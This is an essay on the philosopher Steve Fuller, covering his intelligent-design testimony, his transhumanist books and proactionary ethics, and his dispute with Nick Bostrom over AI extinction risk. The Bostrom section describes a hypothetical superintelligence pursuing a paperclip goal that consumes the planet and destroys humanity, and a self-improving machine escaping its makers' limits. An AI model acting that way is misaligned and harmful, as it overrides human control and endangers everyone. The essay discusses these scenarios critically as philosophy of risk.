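Fuller never said that intelligent design was true. In 2006 he told the *Guardian* that he did not personally favour it but wanted it to have a fair run. In court he had called himself a philosophical naturalist, someone who thinks that the methods of natural science can in principle explain everything. He also distanced himself from much of the movement. When Walczak showed him an article that welcomed creationists of several kinds into one "big tent", Fuller said that some of its contents would not count as science for him. He was defending a narrower version of the theory than most of its supporters held, and the Dover board had not distinguished between the two.

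Fuller developed the historical side of his case in *Science vs. Religion?* (2007) and *Dissent over Descent* (2008), which argue that belief in a designed, intelligible nature drove modern science. He had already sketched the idea for Jones. Scholars in ancient China and India had advanced mathematics and medicine, but on Fuller's account they felt no need to bring everything under one set of laws. He argues that belief in a single creator gave people that need, and that believing he had made them in his image gave them hope of finding the laws. Fuller took part of this from T. H. Huxley, Darwin's defender. According to Fuller, Huxley noticed late in life that the ancients had known something like the Darwinian view of nature, and that it had helped them face death but had given them no reason to do science.

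This is plausible as an account of Newton's motives. It is much harder to show that science needed the belief, because nearly everyone in Newton's England believed in God, including people who did no science. Fuller's own example of Japan also suggests that scientists can work without it now. The Japanese began to import Western science without the theology in the 1860s, and he says that Japan was among the leading scientific powers within 25 years.

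### The critics

Norman Levitt, a mathematician, and Sahotra Sarkar and Michael Ruse, both philosophers of biology, accused Fuller of getting biology and its history wrong. Sarkar found the 2007 book superficial on the disputes it covered. Ruse objected that Darwin had set out to find a cause of evolution and had not just described nature. The same objection applies to Fuller's testimony. He said that the early Darwinians watched birds and collected fossils with no clear idea of how evolution happened until the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky gave them a "mechanism" in 1937. But Darwin had already proposed a mechanism, natural selection, and named it in the title of his book. Fuller also told the court that the Michelson–Morley experiment seemed to show light slowing down against the motion of the Earth. Michelson and Morley had looked for roughly that effect and did not find it.

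When critics said that he was not a scientist, Fuller replied that scientists are specialists who take even neighbouring fields on trust. He thinks that someone trained in the history, philosophy and sociology of science is better placed to say what science is. This is a reasonable defence of his views on what counts as science, but it doesn't excuse his errors about Darwin or Michelson, because the history of science is his own subject.

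Other critics came from STS itself. In 2006 the journal *Social Studies of Science* printed comments by the sociologist Michael Lynch and by Gary Edmond and David Mercer, who work on law and science. They thought Fuller had been naive about courts, and the transcript supports them. He first looked closely at the Dover statement during his deposition, and he had spoken to nobody at the schools about how they used it. Once, when the board's lawyer objected to a question, Fuller began to answer it anyway, and Jones remarked on "the too-helpful witness". Fuller replied in the same journal with "A Step Toward the Legalization of Science Studies", and he did not regret taking part. Testifying was at least consistent with his attack on the neutrality of STS, but it also tied him to the facts of the board's case, which he had not learned.

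Healy (2006), also a sociologist, made the most damaging criticism in *The Revolution will not be Synthesized*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. His criticism was damaging because he accepted so much of what Fuller said. Healy agreed that science is contested and political, but he could not see how this led to teaching intelligent design in schools. Fuller would have to show that biology needs a rival to Darwinism, that intelligent design is the right one, and that high-school students should learn biology the way graduate students learn the sociology of science. Healy found only the analogy that Darwinism had once been in a similar social position. He added that scientific revolutions are by-products of other struggles, so no one can bring one about by changing a school curriculum.

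Susan Spath, who had watched the trial for a group that defends the teaching of evolution, commented under the post that Fuller had romanticized the movement. She wrote that in many American communities, creationism is the orthodoxy and evolution is still struggling for a fair hearing.

Fuller replied in the comments that people can plan a scientific revolution, because the chemist Antoine Lavoisier planned one and succeeded. Such plans sometimes fail, but he thought this one was worth trying because radical alternatives struggle to attract money and people. Yet by Fuller's own account in court, Lavoisier made sense of many puzzling experiments by other chemists. Dembski and Behe had nothing comparable to work with. Unlike the intelligent design movement, Lavoisier also did not start with schoolchildren.

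### From reading God's plan to changing it

In the same reply, Fuller called intelligent design "a means to an end". He wanted to open biology to alternatives, and his own agenda, if he had one, was to keep "a privileged space for humans" in a science that treats all species as equals. He was making the same complaint about biologists that he had made about STS.

Fuller thought humans were special for a theological reason. He told the court that the design argument was originally more about human abilities than about God's existence. If God made us in his image, he said, "we can understand the plan". He therefore thought supporters of intelligent design had chosen the wrong hero in William Paley, the clergyman who argued in 1802 that a watch implies a watchmaker. Paley imagined finding the watch. Fuller preferred Newton, who put himself in the place of someone who could make it. Fuller hoped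 for a single science of design covering organisms, machines, computer programs and societies, and expected it to blur the line between living and non-living things.

Anyone who can take the maker's place might think of making changes, including to human beings. Fuller did not take that step in 2005. A year later, on Crooked Timber, he still described transhumanists from the outside, as enthusiasts on one wing of the Darwinian camp who would "genetically modify us up to the next step on the evolutionary ladder". He made the link himself in his later books, beginning with *Humanity 2.0* in 2011, so his commentators did not invent it. It is less certain that he was heading there all along. Remedios and Dusek's 2018 study, subtitled *The Path of Steve Fuller's Social Epistemology*, makes his route look more continuous than it probably seemed to him at the time.

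The conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, since many Christians believe that God made humans in his image and take this as a reason to leave the human body as it is. Walczak had raised a milder version of the worry when he asked Fuller whether it was blasphemous to treat human makers as a model for God. Fuller said that theologians might well be upset, but he "wouldn't lose sleep over it".

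## Transhumanism, risk and the dispute with Nick Bostrom over AI

Humanity 2.0 is Fuller's name for a future in which someone can be human without having the present human body. He published three books on the idea between 2011 and 2014 and returned to it in 2019. Anyone who wants to change human beings this much has to say what risks are worth taking. Fuller's answer led him into a dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

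### Four books on changing humanity

*Humanity 2.0* (2011) starts from a conflict between our animal nature and our wish to rise above it. Remedios (2013) puts Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, at one pole and Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload their minds into computers, at the other. Fuller leans towards Kurzweil. He defines humanity as organised resistance to natural selection, which people carry out through large collective projects such as Christianity, the university and the state. On this definition, redistributing wealth and redesigning bodies are both part of that resistance.

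The book also tells readers to "suffer smart", which means turning past evil into later good. One of Fuller's models is Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Vietnam War, who later lent money to poor countries as president of the World Bank. Remedios points out that many of those countries could not repay the loans and that some of their governments were corrupt. McNamara seems a poor model, since his attempt to make up for one harm helped cause another.

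*Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2013) is a shorter book on what such a future would mean for philosophy, politics and ethics. In *Proactionary and precautionary principles and welfare state 2.0*, Remedios and Dusek (2018) give three headings for Fuller's possible futures: ecological, biomedical and cybernetic. The biomedical and cybernetic futures roughly match the kinds of transhumanism Fuller discusses most. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wants to keep the present body alive indefinitely, while Kurzweil would leave it behind.

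In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Lipinska (2014) expect the political division between left and right to give way to one between "up-wingers", who want to go beyond nature's limits, and "down-wingers", who want to live within them. They also want to recover what they see as the progressive side of eugenics. Under a scheme they call "hedgenetics", people would hold property rights in their genes, and groups who share a genetic condition could pool their resources.

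In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith welcomed the attempt to bring equality into a movement that mostly trusts the market. They doubted that the new political division was new, since technocrats and romantics had always quarrelled on the left. The property scheme also puzzled them. If a group holds its genes in common to keep companies out, and the knowledge passes into the public domain, it is unclear why anyone should call it property.

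In *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019), Fuller takes up a new subject, death. He takes Nietzsche's announcement that God is dead to mean that people must become gods by their own efforts, through science and technology. If they succeeded, death would be a choice, and people would have to decide what was worth dying for. Fuller calls the study of such decisions "necronomics". In the review *Meditations on a Theme*, Hewitt (2020), a former student, reports that Fuller would lift the taboo on suicide, which could then count as a gift to the people who remain. Writing as Covid-19 spread, Hewitt thought the pandemic showed the book to be prescient, but most governments responded with lockdowns, a very cautious policy.

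In *Blank and Pitiless*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Frodeman (2020) called Fuller the leading philosopher of transhumanism but thought the whole project a mistake. Frodeman argued that people care for one another because they are frail and will die, so a successful transhumanism would end humanity as surely as a failed one. This overstates the case, because someone who could not die might still be lonely or unhappy and need other people. Frodeman also complained that Fuller ignores the danger that only the rich will be able to afford enhancement. This criticism is fair to Fuller's 2019 book but not to the one he wrote with Lipinska, which treats unequal access as a reason to renew the welfare state.

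### A volunteer for a dangerous trial

Suppose a healthy woman volunteers for the first human trial of a treatment meant to improve memory. It has worked in animals, but the researchers tell her that she may not survive. A review board that follows the precautionary principle will refuse the trial until the researchers can show that serious harm is unlikely. According to Fuller's *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance* (2018), the possible benefits would not affect the board's decision.

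Fuller has adopted the proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More introduced in 2004 and which holds that people should take risks for the opportunities they may create. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller says that whoever wants to enforce precaution in a particular case should bear the burden of proof. He doesn't think experiments and simulations can replace what people learn from using a treatment in the real world. He also argues that a species that refuses to change in a changing world endangers itself.

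In his article in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller also argues that review boards today would object to, and might prohibit, much of the path-breaking research that scientists did on humans and other mammals before about 1980. One proposal he discusses would avoid the boards by putting laboratories on ships outside territorial waters, where vetted volunteers could sign private contracts. Fuller insists that the researchers would have to publish all their results, good or bad.

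Fuller went furthest in defending risk-taking in a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank Bostrom co-founded. He compares a volunteer who accepts that she may die to a soldier, and thinks she could become a hero of the transhumanist movement. He wants the law to presume that she can set her own level of risk unless someone proves otherwise.

The institution running the trial would have only limited liability, which presumably means a cap on what it would owe her or her family, so if she dies, she bears most of the harm herself. Fuller lists who should pay if she survives with severe injuries as a question still to solve. This gap is serious because volunteers can survive such injuries. In 2006 an early drug trial in London caused multiple organ failure in six healthy, paid volunteers, all of whom lived. The cap also fits badly with *Towards a Proactionary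 Welfare State* (Fuller, 2014), which called for greater risk-taking to come with "adequate compensation, if not restitution" for the people it harms.

The main ethical objection is that some people would suffer so that others could benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* treats this as the basic moral problem of all such research. Fuller answers that the volunteers agreed to it. He thinks insurance costs are the only obvious reason for today's strict consent rules. But preventing researchers from exploiting poor volunteers is surely another, and in the same essay he admits that such exploitation might happen and that his proposal could make it worse.

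Utopia or Dystopia's blog review *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat* objects that Fuller and Lipinska never show that looser rules would speed up medicine. If looser rules did, the reviewer writes, the Soviet Union should have been one of the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is crude, because Soviet medicine had other problems, but the burden of proof is on Fuller and Lipinska. The reviewer also notes that they say almost nothing about protecting children. Eugenics has usually been about reproduction, and children cannot volunteer for the genes their parents choose.

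Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ less in policy than they appear to. That may be true of More's original version, since *The Proactionary Principle* puts limiting irreversible side effects ahead of limiting temporary ones. Fuller says that proactionary thinkers consider compensation where precautionary thinkers see irreversible loss, but no one can compensate the volunteer if she dies. He and an ordinary review board would give her opposite answers.

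### Extinction as a special case

Nobody can volunteer on behalf of the whole species, and Bostrom is concerned with risks that everyone would share. He calls a risk existential if it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), is about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In the book's best-known example, someone gives such a machine the goal of making paper clips. The machine uses the whole planet for the task and destroys humanity in the process, without any malice.

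Fuller replied in two IEET essays, in September 2015 and March 2016. In the first, he complained that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and ignores what a superintelligence might make possible, which he found "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". The complaint was never quite fair, and Fuller himself wrote in the second essay that Bostrom did not want to stop AI research. It is also wrong about Bostrom's later work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He reaches this result by considering only people who already exist, which leaves open how much weight future generations should have.

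Fuller also thinks that Bostrom is wrong to start from human extinction. He argues that a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and gives climate change and nuclear war as examples. He is probably right about those, but he offers no reason to think that a machine that needed the planet for something else would stop before killing everyone.

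Bostrom had already explained in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper, why he treats extinction separately, even if it is less likely. He argues that people learned to cope with danger by trial and error, through wars, epidemics and earthquakes that left survivors. Nobody can learn that way from extinction. He calls even the worst of those disasters "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, because they did not determine the long-term fate of the species. Although this sounds cold, it is a reason to treat extinction as different in kind from a very large disaster, and Fuller's essays do not answer it.

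In the second IEET essay, Fuller compares existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the fear of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God despite one's doubts. He thinks Bostrom's argument likewise attaches an enormous loss to a very unlikely event. The comparison depends on the event being very unlikely, which Fuller mostly assumes when he needs to argue for it. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. They already worried about the subject, but their estimate is far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspicious. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, observe that AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own technology.

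Fuller claims that people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would kill everyone, and that they are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. The first claim is irrelevant if a superintelligence keeps improving itself, because what its makers could build no longer limits what it can do. The second has held so far only because every past mistake has left survivors.

### Cyborgs and changing values

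Fuller's most interesting objection is that Bostrom separates people from machines too sharply. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks. He points out that Linnaeus named our species *Homo sapiens* for its mind rather than its body, and that such a mind might do better outside that body. If people gradually merge with their machines, there may be no separate humanity for a superintelligence to destroy.

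This could happen, but only if the merging came first or at least kept pace with the machines. It also would not help if the surviving machine's only goal were to make paper clips. Bostrom's definition of existential risk does not require people to keep their present bodies. He and Fuller could agree that a machine might carry on the human project, but they would still have to ask whether this particular machine was doing so.

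Fuller thinks a greater danger comes from what social psychologists call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want the kind of world they think is most likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. His 2014 essay gives the example of the car. Opponents were right that it would pollute the air and cut people off from nature, but a new generation grew up valuing speed and convenience and did not want horses back. He considers such a change successful if the next generation sees it as an improvement.

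Almost any change could pass this test, as long as the people who would have objected are gone. At the end of the 2015 essay, Fuller concedes that people who do not survive the transition, or who formed their values before it, might judge it differently. This weakens the test more than he acknowledges. Frodeman makes a similar point about the industrial revolution, whose factory workers would probably not have agreed to suffer for later generations. After an extinction, there would be no later generation to approve of the change.

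### The day after disaster

Fuller wants people to imagine that some catastrophes have already happened and redesign the world accordingly, instead of trying to prevent every one. He takes the idea from Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation. Kahn asked how the survivors would rebuild after a nuclear war that killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the world's population, and what technologies they would need the next day. Fuller adds that the survivors might rebuild faster than their ancestors had built, just as countries that industrialised late could learn from those that had done so earlier.

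Fuller explains what such preparation should look like with a distinction from archaeology between reliable and maintainable artefacts. A reliable artefact can withstand every stress its maker expects, most of which never occur. A maintainable one breaks more easily, but its user can quickly replace the part that fails. For example, a hunter might carry one very strong spear, or a lighter one with spare points. Fuller prefers the maintainable kind because nobody can list all the disasters in advance. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fit his first essay, which praised "overdesign", the defining feature of reliable artefacts.

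He says that this planning is useful even if disaster never comes. He argues that Cold War preparations for a nuclear war that never happened produced the internet and much of the wealth of Silicon Valley. His account of the internet is only partly right. Paul Baran at RAND did design a network to survive a nuclear attack, but the people who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to share expensive computers.

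Even if Fuller's history were entirely accurate, it would show only that military research can have useful by-products, not that Kahn's plans would have worked, because nobody had to use them. Fuller also compares Kahn's approach only with unilateral disarmament, although governments at the time were negotiating test bans and arms limits. Such efforts to prevent war may be part of the reason people were able to enjoy the internet in peacetime.

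Fuller ends the second essay with a practical proposal that is better than his argument for it. He suggests that social scientists show experts and laypeople scenarios in which harmless trends combine to cause damage, and ask what they could least do without. Their answers would guide research. Such a survey would be useful for floods, blackouts and pandemics, and governments could carry it out while trying to prevent disasters that nobody would survive.

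### On chatbots and unread research

Fuller's more recent remarks on AI mostly concern knowledge and universities. In Times Higher Education's *Are human academics already on the way out?*, he predicted that AI would do some academic research within a generation, because peer review and constant citation had made so much of it mechanical. He expected that universities would still need a few people for truly creative work. He was also one of sixteen contributors to *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a collective article on what ChatGPT-4 means for philosophy and education.

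In *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, a Futures Podcast episode recorded live in November 2025, Fuller says that chatbots surprise people partly because they draw on writings that hardly anyone has read. By his estimate, about 80 per cent of academic publications go more or less uncited or unread, since researchers who want jobs and grants all work on the same fashionable problems. He thinks that an AI system does not share this bias and could find answers that nobody has put together, which he calls "undiscovered public knowledge".

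Fuller had long made this complaint about how research circulates, but now he saw a possible remedy. He is probably too confident that it is unbiased. Famous papers appear repeatedly in the human writing that an AI system learns from, because textbooks, reviews and news reports discuss them, while neglected papers may appear only once. Fuller did not return to superintelligence or his dispute with Bostrom in that conversation.

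*Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), a MediaPost column by Steven Rosenbaum, quotes Fuller as saying that AI's mixing and matching of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". The remark sounds like Fuller's *Post-Truth*, but the exact wording calls for some care because, five months before the column appeared, Rosenbaum admitted that his own book on AI and truth contained "a handful" of misattributed or synthetic quotations (Knibbs, 2026, *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain How He Used AI*).
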